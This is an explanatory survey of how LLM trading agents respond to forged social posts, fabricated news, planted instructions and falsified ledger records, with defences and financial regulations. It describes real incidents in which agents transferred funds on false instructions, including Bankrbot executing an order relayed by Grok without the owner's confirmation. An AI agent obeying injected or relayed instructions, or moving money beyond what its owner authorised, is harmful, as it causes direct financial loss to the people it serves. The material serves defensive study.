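The role tests used only the GPT-4.1 family, which is no longer current. Newer models may resist some of the attacks but are unlikely to resist all of them. Wang and Saxena cite studies in which hidden instructions still worked against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* reports critical weaknesses in all four roles on six technology stocks, but it tests the same roles and attacks as Na and colleagues, so it adds little independent confirmation.

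The backtests also left out trading costs, slippage (the difference between an order's expected and actual price) and position sizing. An attack that makes a team trade often would cost the team more in practice than in the backtests. Every purchase used all the available money, so the backtests could not measure the effect of a risk manager reducing a position, which is one of its main jobs.

The five assets are among the most widely covered in the world. To replace a tenth of the news about Apple, a forger would have to place many articles where the agents would find them. For a small company like Norvale, with perhaps ten articles a month, one forged article would be enough.

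## False posts and news, and how analysts' reports are combined

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* compares the agents' forecasts with and without false social media posts, which shows how far a false story moved each agent and which agent weakened it. An attack success rate can't show this because it counts only the final decisions that an attack changed.

### Analysts, coordinators, controllers and executors

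The study's general model divides a trading team into four stages. Analysts read data and write reports. Coordinators merge the reports into one view of each share. Controllers check that view or a draft order against limits on position size, borrowing and losses, and can change or stop the trade. Executors send the order to the market. Each agent can be a language model or ordinary code, and a team doesn't need to have controllers or executors.

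In this model, the researchers classify TradingAgents' bull and bear research agents and its trader as coordinators, and its risk team and manager as controllers. The controller label is generous, because controllers in the model enforce limits, and Wang and Saxena's audit found no enforced position limit in the TradingAgents code.

For the main test, the researchers built a team of three analysts (covering social media, news and company accounts), a coordinator, a controller and an executor. The team ran on GPT-4o mini and traded only Apple shares, from 1 November to 1 December 2021. One attacker wrote only strongly negative posts about Apple, and another wrote positive and negative posts at random. The researchers set the attacker's share of the posts that the social media analyst read at levels from 15% to 75%, but did not test whether an attacker could get posts into the feed.

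### How much of a false signal the coordinator passes on

The belief shift is an agent's average forecast under attack minus its average forecast without the attack, taken over all days and shares. Suppose an analyst's forecasts for Norvale on three days are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 without false posts, and −0.2, −0.4 and 0 with them. The differences are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, so the belief shift is −0.6. This number doesn't translate directly into dollars, but it can be used to compare agents. Positive and negative differences cancel, so an attack that raises a forecast one day and lowers it the next can have a belief shift of zero.

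The table shows the results for the attacker who wrote only negative posts, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the change in the month's return, in percentage points.

| Attacker's share of posts | Social media analyst's shift | Coordinator's shift | Share passed on | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.777 | −0.409 | 53% | −0.6 |
| 30% | −1.084 | −0.544 | 50% | −3.2 |
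| 45% | −1.204 | −0.544 | 45% | −3.6 |
| 60% | −1.291 | −0.642 | 50% | −4.3 |
| 75% | −1.413 | −0.594 | 42% | −4.4 |

Five times as many false posts shifted the analyst less than twice as much, so a fund can't assume that a small share of false posts will do little harm.

The coordinator passed on about half of the shift. If the news and accounts analysts kept their forecasts, a simple average of all three would have passed on only a third. The coordinator therefore seems to have given the analyst whose forecast shifted more weight than either of the other two.

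A coordinator does not always dampen shifts in an analyst's forecasts. When 75% of the posts were random, the analyst's forecasts rose by 0.280 on average and the coordinator's rose by 0.360.

### Single agent, paired coordinators and triangulation

The researchers then ran the attack with negative posts on four other arrangements:

- A single agent reads the posts, news and accounts itself and decides how much to hold.
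- Two coordinators read all three analysts' reports and exchange views, and their views are then fused into one.
- A bull coordinator looks only for positive signals and a bear coordinator only for negative ones, and another coordinator weighs their two cases.
- In the pairwise design, three coordinators each combine two kinds of evidence: accounts with posts, posts with news, and news with accounts. A final coordinator has instructions to favour views that agree and give less weight to outliers.

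| Arrangement | Final shift, 15% false posts | Final shift, 75% false posts | Share of analyst's shift passed on | Change in return, all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.148 | −1.386 | n/a | −6.2 to −5.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.409 | −0.594 | 42–53% | −4.4 to −0.6 |
| Two coordinators | −0.281 | −0.480 | 37–41% | −2.4 to −0.3 |
| Bull and bear | −0.403 | −0.590 | 56–63% | −1.3 to −0.1 |
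| Pairwise | −0.314 | −0.397 | 31–40% | −1.1 to +0.1 |

The single agent moved far more than any team, even though it had the same genuine news and accounts. In the teams, two of the three analysts never saw the false posts, so they could still give the coordinators an unaffected view. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that errors do much less damage when only one agent receives them.

The bull and bear design, which *Contagion on the Trading Floor* presents as a defence, produced almost the same final belief shift as the single coordinator. With 75% false posts, the bull coordinator's forecast moved by −0.211 and the bear's by −0.084, but the fused forecast moved by −0.590, more than the two shifts combined. The posts could explain this if they changed how much weight the final coordinator gave each forecast. For example, if the bull forecasts +1 and the bear −1, equal weights give 0,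 but giving the bear 70% of the weight produces −0.4 without either forecast moving.

One of the pairwise design's three coordinators combines only news and accounts, and one coordinator's forecast barely moved, by −0.024 to −0.043. This explains the design's advantage more simply than its voting rule does. It also means the researchers are wrong to claim that the fused forecast moved less than all three inputs. With 15% false posts, the fused forecast moved by −0.314, close to the inputs' plain average of −0.307. With 75%, it did somewhat better than the average, moving by −0.397 compared with −0.467.

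An instruction to favour agreement could backfire because two of the three coordinators read the social media analyst's report. A false story about Norvale could make those two agree and leave the unaffected coordinator looking like the outlier. That didn't happen in these tests, but weighting the coordinators by how independent their sources are would be safer.

### The same tests on a second model

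The researchers repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and kept the share, month, prompts and attackers the same.

| Arrangement | Final shift, 15% false posts | Final shift, 75% false posts | Share of analyst's shift passed on | Change in return, all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.459 | −1.859 | n/a | −5.2 to −4.5 |
| One coordinator | −0.554 | −0.871 | 48–54% | −6.1 to −1.5 |
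| Two coordinators | −0.634 | −0.879 | 72–83% | −2.1 to −1.5 |
| Bull and bear | −0.293 | −0.369 | 28–34% | −0.9 to +0.4 |
| Pairwise | −0.247 | −0.334 | 22–26% | −0.8 to +0.2 |

With Qwen, the single agent again moved most. Two coordinators, which had helped with GPT-4o mini, were no better than one, while the bull and bear design now helped a great deal. Only the pairwise design clearly beat the single coordinator on both models.

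Even that ranking is uncertain. The social media analyst comes before the coordinators, so their arrangement should not affect its forecast. Yet with GPT-4o mini and 75% false posts, the analyst's shift ranged from −1.057 to −1.413 across the four teams. Unless the coordinators fed something back to the analyst, this difference of 0.36 is variation between runs. It is larger than the difference of about 0.20 between the final shifts of the pairwise design and the single coordinator. The single agent differs from the teams by about 0.8 or more, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

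### One share in one month

The trading results are weaker evidence than the belief shifts. Random posts, which carried no information, raised the team's return by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points with GPT-4o mini, so differences of a point or two between the coordinator designs mean little. The single agent's loss of more than five points is larger, but it comes from one stock in one month. If Apple had fallen sharply that month, false bad news might have saved the fund money.

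The Sharpe ratios are even harder to interpret. With bull and bear coordinators and 45% false posts, the ratio rose by 5.5 under attack while the return fell by 0.1 points. When the researchers attacked TradingAgents itself with 15% false posts, its Sharpe ratio rose by 7.8 while its return fell by 2.1 points. They attribute this rise to calmer trading, since returns varied less, and do not claim that the attack made the system more profitable.

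An annualised Sharpe ratio computed from one month, or about 21 trading days, has a standard error of roughly √(252 / 21), or 3.5. Comparing runs over the same days removes some of this error, but averaging five runs still leaves a sample of only about 21 days. An improvement under attack is therefore better explained by noise than by robustness.

The month also falls within both models' training periods, so their training data may have included how Apple's shares performed. The attackers followed fixed scripts and used only social media. An attacker who saw that the posts weren't working could change them or plant the same story in the news, which would leave the coordinators with one fewer unaffected analyst.

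TradingAgents passed on little of the false signal in these tests. Its analyst's shift grew from −0.788 to −1.369, while its fused shift shrank from −0.247 to −0.152. But Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Track or Follow?* that such coordinators dampen a false signal without limiting how far it can move a decision.

### Fabricated news on fifteen stocks

A false report of a specific event poses a different problem from a stream of gloomy posts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) added fabricated items to the news that trading agents read and collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main test used a single GPT-4o mini agent that follows price trends. In that test, they counted an attack as successful if the agent made any change to its action or the number of shares, a looser standard than Na and colleagues used.

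Fabricated information succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs on average, and planted instructions succeeded in 14% of 3,000. The 14% rises to 16% if we exclude a kind of instruction that could not work because the agent had no tools. Claims of a specific event succeeded more often (79%) than vague claims about market mood (51%). The agent never changed its decision in 150 repeated runs without an attack, so random variation can't explain these rates. However, the runs start from only 15 original decisions, one for each stock on the same day, and the average rate varied from 34% to 87% between stocks.

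Na and colleagues found no significant difference between invented articles and hidden instructions. The two studies used different agents and instructions, which may explain why their results differ.

Larger models helped only partly. On the five strongest attacks, the average success rate was 65% with GPT-4o mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5. GPT-4o rejected a false panel of price indicators that contradicted the real ones in its prompt, but 93% of attacks that used a false event still worked, because nothing in the prompt contradicted the event. OpenAI has since released newer models.

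Test results also depend on how the false item is presented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack when the item was marked as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46% of runs when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. A fund that tests its agents with clearly marked attacks could therefore badly overestimate their resistance.

Wang and Saxena also compared ways of combining agents, using eight of the stocks.

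| Arrangement | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

The false story appeared in at least one agent's report in every team run. The aggregator turned it into a cautious summary, and the trader usually did not act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. The central structure that Na and colleagues tested did much worse than this aggregator, and their peer revision did better than this debate. A builder can't infer safety from a structure's name, because the result also depends on which agents read the false item and what the combining agent does with it.

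The aggregator's 9% is encouraging, but its three analysts all read the same news from different viewpoints, which Wang and Saxena note is not independent confirmation. They also have not yet tested the attacks alongside genuine reports that contradict the false one.

### Why reading the text is not enough

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that checks only content can't reliably separate false news from real news. For example, if two reports state in the same words that Norvale has won a $40 million order, and only one is true, the filter must pass both or block both. If it blocks more plausible forgeries, it will also block more genuine reports that look like them.

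A test of the signs that make a report look credible, such as a named source, supports the argument. Removing these signs from one false claim, without changing the claim itself, cut its success rate from 100% to zero. Real breaking news carries the same signs, so a filter that blocked reports with them would also stop the agent from reacting to real events.

The argument applies fully only when the forgery looks like real news, and careless forgeries often don't. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested a filter that measures how predictable an article's wording is to a language model, since text from language models tends to be unusually predictable. The filter caught every fabricated article at a setting that removed 5% of real ones. It caught only 31% of fabricated articles after they changed how the model generated them. A content filter can still be useful as a quick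 first screen, but a fund needs to know how many real reports it blocks. The fund also should not consider an article verified just because it passed the filter.

### Checking where a report came from

Giving a language model an item's provenance, the record of where it came from, may have little effect on the model's output. Lu and Zhang had small models forecast the answers to 500 questions, mostly from prediction markets, using a collection of 17.4 million news articles. They added five false articles per question and labelled them as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or outlets common in the collection. The forecasts moved by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, so the label made practically no difference.

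Filtering articles by source in code worked better, but only when the publisher labels were accurate. When a program accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers, false articles from unknown publishers had no measurable effect. But when the same articles carried an accepted publisher's name, they pushed 77% of the forecasts they could reverse to the other side of the 50% line. For Norvale, the program would have to fetch the announcement directly from the stock exchange or verify a digital signature, because anyone can type a publisher's name.

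Lu and Zhang also made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This almost eliminated the effect of one false article, but with five, the attack still succeeded in 52% of cases because most of the forecasts then came from false articles. A median, like a vote among analysts, helps only if the attacker can't supply most of the reports.

A claim from a verified source can still be false, as the hoax from the Associated Press's hacked account showed. Wang and Saxena therefore also propose confirming claims with independent sources. But waiting for confirmation could delay the response to an early report that is true but that no company has confirmed yet.

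For earnings news, waiting may do little harm. Feng and colleagues matched 2,709 news items about earnings with the companies' official filings and found that 72% appeared after the filing, typically about half an hour later. In those cases, a program could look up the filing as soon as the item arrived. They also compared a model's reading of many kinds of news with the share price's reaction. The correlation was 0.119 over the day of the event and the next, but only 0.023 when measured from the first trade after publication. Much of the price movement had happened before an agent could have read the news. These were large, closely watched companies, and the share price of a smaller one like Norvale may react to news more slowly.

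### Limiting what one report can do

A fund that can't verify a report in time can limit how much it trades on that report. In a backtest by Wang and Saxena, each false item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. They propose requiring stronger evidence for larger position changes, but have not tested this.

The owner of the Norvale fund might allow unverified news to change a holding by at most 1% of the fund, or $20,000. At $50 a share, the forged order could then lead the fund to buy only 400 shares instead of the 2,000 that the 5% limit allows. If the price fell by 10% after the forgery was discovered, the fund would lose $2,000 instead of $10,000. The limit would have to apply to all unverified news about Norvale together, since otherwise the fund could buy 400 shares for each of five forged stories. The limit would also slow the fund's selling when bad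 news was true but not yet confirmed.

Limits of this kind can also protect the wider market. In Wang and Saxena's earlier simulation, one fake headline made 400 agents crash the price, but adding fixed loss limits outside the models prevented the crash. The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

Feng and colleagues built a system that sets such limits in code. Each week it ranks 100 large US companies using prices, accounts and economic data, with a target of 20 holdings. News can add a company to the portfolio only if the company already ranks in the top 30, and can't raise a holding above the size that the other data support. News alone can halve a holding in the top 10 but can't remove it, because removal requires a serious official filing or an abnormal fall in the share price.

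The limits held in every test, but attacks still worked within them. Invented facts got a company into the portfolio in 22.5% of attempts, and false press releases did so in 31.5%. False bad news removed or halved a holding in 57% of attempts. Two kinds of planted instruction failed in all 173 attempts each, and items that simply labelled themselves as good news also never succeeded. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't move share prices, because prices feed the ranking that limits what the news can change.

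When one model read all the news about a company together, 0.1% of attacks meant to add a company succeeded, compared with 10.5% when the model judged each item separately. The rate fell because the system had learned from past returns to give that model's judgement almost no positive weight, not because the model recognised the forgeries. When the researchers reversed the weight, the rate rose to 21.9%. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a system is ignoring the news.

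Reading each item separately did make the attacks easier to trace. The system records how much each news item contributed to a change in the portfolio, and in 88% of the successful attacks the false item was at the top of that record. A supervisor who opened the record would know which item to check first.

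## A paper trading account with fixed rules behind the agents

In Feng and colleagues' system, news could still bring a new company into the portfolio. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this: two agents write reports, but fixed rules choose the shares, set the size of each holding and place the orders. The system traded for almost six months in a paper account, where a broker simulates trades at market prices with pretend money, and it finished well ahead of the US stock market. The account ran without the language models the whole time, so they contributed nothing to that result.

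### What the two agents can change

The news agent reads up to 20 headlines about one company and returns a score and a confidence level. The macro agent reads market figures and general market news, then returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of five recommendations, from "aggressive buy" to "aggressive sell". Both run on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The coordinator is ordinary code, and the agents never exchange messages.

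The code ranks about 160 companies by momentum, meaning how much their share prices have risen over the past one and three months, and aims to hold the top ten. It then sizes each holding in proportion to

0.95 × momentum value + 0.05 × (combined score ÷ 100)²

The news agent supplies about 15% of the combined score. Suppose Norvale has a momentum value of 2 and a combined score of 60, for a result of 1.918. If very favorable news raises the agent's score from 50 to 100, the combined score rises to 67.5 and the result to 1.923. Norvale's share of the portfolio might rise from 12.50% to 12.53%. A forged story could therefore do very little harm through this agent, but a true report of fraud would also barely change the portfolio.

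The macro agent has more power because its score helps to set the cash reserve. The code averages it with a score calculated from market figures. The reserve is zero if the average is 75 or more, 5% if it is at least 60, 10% if it is at least 45, and 20% if it is lower. In a later simulation of 13 March 2026, the calculated score was 42.3 and the agent's was 48.3. Their average of 45.3 was just above the 45 threshold, so the reserve was 10% instead of 20%.

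Jia and colleagues compared three levels of power:

| Setting | News agent | Macro agent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not used | Not used |
| Advisory | Slightly adjusts the size of holdings | Supplies half of the score that sets the cash reserve |
| Sizing | Same as advisory | Its recommendation sets the cash reserve directly, from 0% to 40% |

As in the systems that decide permission in code, the code here ignores an agent's written reasoning, so the agent can't gain power by arguing well. Jia and colleagues also list a person who authorises the final trade, but they don't report how often that person refused a trade.

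### When a report is missing or unreadable

The code expects each report in a fixed format and uses a fallback if it can't read one. In the fallback, the code scores headlines using a list of positive and negative words, and the calculated score alone sets the cash reserve. A macro report without a score also triggers the fallback, but if a news report has no score, the code fills in a neutral one instead.

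The portfolio therefore always gets a number, which keeps it trading but can hide a failure. A neutral score for Norvale might mean that the good and bad news balanced out, or that the agent omitted the score.

In logged test calls, the code could not read 6.9% of the news agent's replies. The rate was 27.7% for companies with at least 16 headlines, because long replies often hit a length limit. If an accounting scandal led to many headlines about Norvale, the agent would be most likely to fail on the day its reading mattered most, and the system would use the word list instead. In September, after the period the account record covers, Jia and colleagues changed the system to log whether each answer came from the model or the fallback, and why.

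### What the 34.5% gain measures

The account started with $100,000 on 11 March 2026 and had gained 34.5% by 28 August. Over the same dates, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, gained 14.4%. The account was also much riskier, with a largest fall from a peak of 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for SPY. Its Sharpe ratio was lower, at 1.46 against 2.10. Most of its advantage over SPY came from a rise in the spring, and it lost much of that gain in the summer.

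The account used the fallbacks throughout, so every news score came from the word list and every macro score from the calculation. Jia and colleagues say this plainly, but an owner who saw only the account's value could easily credit the agents with the profit.

The gain is evidence only about how a momentum strategy performed in one half-year. That evidence is imperfect because the rules changed during the period and the account made no trades for 17 sessions in March and April. The large fall also shows a limit of fixed rules. The code capped each company's target at 25% of the portfolio, but ten fast-rising shares can fall together, and no rule limited how much the fund could hold in one industry.

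### Replaying the same months with the agents switched on

To estimate what the agents would have done, Jia and colleagues collected the models' answers on 31 August and replayed the trading rules over 119 days. Some of the data in this replay came from later in the day than the simulated purchases, which could make the results look better than they should, so they also ran a second replay in which each day's assessments took effect only at the next session. The table shows the returns and those of portfolios that always kept the same share in cash. SPY gained 14.8% in this period.

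| Policy | Same-session replay | Next-session replay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no language models | 56.38% | 72.01% |
| Advisory | 55.54% | 71.05% |
| Sizing | 58.72% | 78.30% |
| Always 5% cash | 58.95% | 77.14% |
| Always 0% cash | 61.32% | 81.99% |

In the same-session replay, using the agents as advisers lowered the return by 0.8 percentage points, and letting the macro agent set the cash reserve raised it by 2.3 points. Both differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the second runs from −3.1 to +15.6 points.

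The replay's errors are larger than either difference. Without any language models, it beat the actual account by 25.8 points over the dates they shared, partly because it traded during weeks when the account did not. Delaying every assessment by a session also raised the baseline's return by almost 16 points, although there is no obvious reason older information should help. A method this sensitive can't detect whether the agents added or lost a point or two.

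### What a fixed cash reserve says about the agent's judgement

The sizing setting had the highest return of the three in both replays, but this doesn't show that the macro agent judged the market well. On 113 of the 117 days with a readable answer, the agent recommended "scale in", which the code translated into a 5% cash reserve. A portfolio that always held 5% in cash did almost exactly as well without calling a model. Holding no cash did better still, as expected with a rising portfolio.

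A smaller cash reserve can therefore explain the extra return, without any skill in choosing when to hold cash. The agent's judgement might still prove useful in a crash, but SPY never fell more than about 6% from its peak, so the agent had little reason to recommend holding more cash. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of cash, because the fixed-cash portfolio used the baseline's share scores. Jia and colleagues decided not to give the agent this power. A fund could run the same inexpensive test on any risk agent by replacing it with the agent's most common answer and comparing the results.

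The news agent did no better. It made about 130 of the 131 model calls on a typical day, but turning on only this agent never changed which companies the rules selected and moved an average of 0.1% of the portfolio. Its scores were right about the direction of the next day's share price 49.4% of the time, the same as the word list. Always predicting a rise would have been right more than 51% of the time. Jia and colleagues plan to stop using the agent's scores to size positions and to test whether it can find companies worth considering.

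### Calling an agent only when its answer could matter

The macro agent can change the cash reserve only by moving the average of its own score and the calculated score across a threshold. The two scores differed by 5 points on average, which puts their average 2.5 points away from the calculated score. That is often enough to cross the threshold at 60 when the calculated score is 59, but rarely enough when it is 52, at least 7 points from the nearest threshold.

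Jia and colleagues used this distance to decide when to call the agents. Calling them only on days when the calculated score was within 4 points of a threshold meant calling them on 79 of the 119 days, and it kept all 31 changes to the cash reserve. A more intuitive rule called them on days with economic announcements, company results, sharp market moves or heavy news. It selected 66 days but kept only 17 of the changes, about as many as 66 days chosen at random would have kept.

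The savings were small, since the macro agent makes one call a day, which costs about 1.4 cents. The distance might be more useful to a human supervisor with limited time, who could read the macro report only on days when it might move money. But the test measured only whether the agent changed the reserve, not whether the changes were good, so a rule that preserves every change would also preserve any bad ones.

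### Shorter reports and different recommendations

Cutting the explanation from a report makes it easier for code to read. When Jia and colleagues asked the macro agent for only a score, a confidence level and a recommendation, code could read all 119 replies. Their average length fell from 2,132 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 40.

The scores barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two formats, but the recommendations changed on 57 of the 117 comparable days. The long format produced "scale in" on 113 days and "hold" on 4, while the short format produced "scale in" on 59 and "hold" on 60. In the sizing setting, this would have raised the average cash reserve from about 5% to about 7.5%. A fund that shortened its reports to fix a technical fault would have changed its investment policy without deciding to, and a test that checked only whether the reports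 were readable would have missed the change.

Supervisors could not always rely on the explanations either. The news agent had instructions to consider several market indicators it never received, and about half of its usable replies mentioned at least one of them. Jia and colleagues have since removed that instruction. Among replies that leaned clearly one way, 5.8% counted more good headlines than bad but gave a negative score, or the reverse. The code trades on the score, so a person who read only the headline counts would have expected the opposite adjustment.

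### When the account record is wrong

Even good rules depend on knowing what the fund already owns. The code compares the target portfolio with the current holdings and trades the difference, so an error in the recorded holdings leads to a wrong order. While rebuilding their account's history, Jia and colleagues found that an order still waiting at the broker could lead to a duplicate purchase, so the system now stops if any order is pending.

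In *TradeTrap*, Yan and colleagues falsified such records on purpose. They divide a trading agent into four components: market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution. They report tests of the first three. In each test, an agent had $5,000 to trade about 100 US stocks in October 2025, with no trading fees. As in their fake-news test, they used an adaptive agent, which was free to choose its steps, and a procedural agent, which had to follow a fixed sequence.

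| What the agent saw | Agent | Return with true records | Return with false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trades that never happened | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Past trades that never happened | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| A holding that always read zero | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| A holding that never shrank | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The procedural agent kept selling a holding that seemed never to shrink. Once the real shares were gone, it was selling short, and its losses grew as the market rose. It ended the month with $1,928.82. The cash balance kept rising because short sales bring in cash, so a supervisor watching only that figure would have thought the account was doing well.

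The adaptive agent made the opposite mistake. It saw no shares in its account after each purchase and kept buying more. Its largest holding averaged 44% of the portfolio, up from 26%. Its return rose only because the share price did, and the same error would have produced a large loss if the price had fallen, so the higher return is not evidence that the agent traded well.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents are especially vulnerable because they blindly trust a corrupted record. The results don't establish this, because the procedural and adaptive agents received different false holdings. An agent that keeps buying eventually runs out of cash, but one that keeps selling short can continue until something outside it intervenes, and nothing in this test did. When both agents received false trade histories, the adaptive agent lost more. The paper also reports only one result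 for each condition, covering a single month.

Comparing the agent's record with the separate log of true positions could have exposed the false holdings at once, because the test changed only what the agent saw. Suppose the fund buys 2,000 Norvale shares at $50, exactly its 5% limit, but the agent's record still shows zero. The agent orders another 2,000 on each of the next two days. A gate that checks orders against the broker's record refuses the second order, but one that uses the agent's false record approves all three and leaves the fund with 15% of its money in Norvale.

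### A wallet agent that gave away its tokens

A real agent made a similar mistake in February 2026 without any attacker. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency, a social media account and permission to trade. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly sending a few hundred dollars' worth to people who asked for money.

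In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) explains that the agent's session crashed and he had to start a new one. The agent recovered the habit by reading its old conversations, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly that amount and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

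The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. At the market price, Pash puts it at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold them for only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. The summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's more detailed account says the agent understood the request but misread its own balance, though he is the only source for what happened inside the system.

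Comparing the balance before and after the purchase, a protection Pash himself names, would have shown the number of tokens bought. A transfer cap enforced in code would also have stopped a payment more than a thousand times larger than intended. A second agent that read only the first agent's message, "send the tokens I just bought", would have had no reason to object.

Other reported losses involved deliberate deception. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker allegedly entered the control panel of a crypto agent called AIXBT on 18 March 2025 and queued two false instructions, which led the agent to send away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. The entry rests on one news report. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives a similar figure and attributes the explanation to the account's maintainer. If that explanation is right, access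 to the control panel was enough to move money without separate approval.

In May 2026, a user reportedly had the chatbot Grok translate a coded message and pass it to Bankrbot, a trading agent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankrbot treated the translation as an order and transferred tokens worth about $200,000, apparently without confirming that the wallet's owner wanted the transfer. Linked funds were later returned or converted.

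Ordinary investors can now connect agents to their own accounts, and they generally bear the losses from such mistakes. Finder's *What happens to your money* reviewed the terms of five US platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Coinbase lets customers keep an agent in a separate account and cap the size of its trades, which limits losses in advance. Robinhood also uses a separate account and sends a notification for each trade, but a customer who learns of a mistaken trade from a notification can only try to undo it.

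## What trading rules demand of risk control, and how it failed at JPMorgan in 2012

A private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account can often choose whether to cap its trades, but a firm that trades by algorithm as a business has much less choice. European and US rules specify which limits an order must pass before the firm sends it, who controls those limits and who watches the trading. The rules are older than today's trading agents and place these duties on firms and people. An agent can help a firm meet those duties, but the firm remains responsible.

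### What EU law requires

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supplements the EU directive on financial markets. Under that directive, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides details of an order, such as timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A pipeline that sends its trader agent's orders straight to a broker fits this definition. The current TradingAgents code only returns a rating, so it probably doesn't fit until someone connects it to an account.

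The firm must separate its trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Someone designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm uses it, and again before any substantial update. The firm must record each material change to the software, who made it and who approved it. The firm stays fully responsible for its duties even if it buys the software from another company.

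Before each order is sent, the firm's systems must apply limits that block orders priced too far from the market and cap order value, order volume and the number of messages sent to an exchange. They must also switch off a strategy after it repeats a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on. To send a blocked order, the firm needs its risk function to verify the order and a designated person to authorise it. This exception covers one trade and is allowed only in unusual circumstances.

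Article 12 also requires "kill functionality", an emergency measure that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it is connected to. If a fund has bought 1,200 Norvale shares and has an order for another 800 waiting, using it cancels the order for 800 and leaves the fund with the 1,200.

While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function must both monitor its trading in real time. The risk function must not report to that trader and must be able to challenge them. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also compare its own trading logs with the records of its brokers and exchanges, a check that would have exposed the false holdings in the *TradeTrap* tests.

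The UK kept a copy of the European Commission regulation after leaving the EU. According to the government's legislation website, two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), may have made amendments that the published copy does not show. A UK firm therefore has to check the regulators' own websites for changes.

### Limits under the broker's control in the US

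In the US, brokers bear the main duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. According to the SEC staff's summary, the systems must also block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, restrict access to authorised people and send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

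The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker with market access to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The National Law Review reports that a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a broker, if that customer is better placed to apply them and isn't trading for its own account. A broker may also use another company's risk software, but it must keep exclusive control of it and investigate how it works instead of relying on the seller's description. DFIN (2026), which sells compliance products, described the rule in March 2026 as still in force and as requiring the broker's chief executive to certify the controls.

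The Norvale fund therefore has a second set of limits that its agents cannot change. But the broker sets these limits to protect itself and the market, and they may be far looser than the owner's 5%. A broker that lets the fund spend all $2 million would not object to a $150,000 purchase.

In August 2012, a software update failed to reach one of the servers at Knight Capital, a US broker, and that server then sent orders that nobody intended. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected that limit to any automatic control. The options-trading system whose validation functions never called its limits has the same fault.

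Buying a control from a vendor can hide such faults. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokers' regulator FINRA, lists firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, and firms that let a trading venue set their financial thresholds. A broker that bought a ready-made risk agent, knowing only that it had been prompted to be conservative, would be in much the same position.

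### Testing an agent team against the duties

Neither set of rules was written with language models in mind, so dividing the work among a risk agent, code and people takes some interpretation. The table shows one reasonable division.

| Duty | How a risk agent could help | What fixed code should do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trading from control | Hardly at all | Prevent the trading side from editing limits | Control the risk agent from outside the trading desk |
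| Test and approve changes | Suggest unusual test cases | Run the tests and record the versions | Authorise the change |
| Limit each order | Point out a risk that no limit covers | Block the order | Set the limit |
| Allow an exception | Gather the evidence | Hold the order until approval | Verify and authorise it |
| Cancel waiting orders | Recommend it | Cancel them at once | Have access to the switch and decide when to use it |
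| Monitor in real time | Explain an alert | Raise the alert within five seconds | Respond, both as trader and as risk staff |
| Compare records with the broker's | Summarise the differences | Make the comparison | Resolve them |
| Keep US controls with the broker | Advise the broker | Apply the broker's thresholds | Review and certify the controls |

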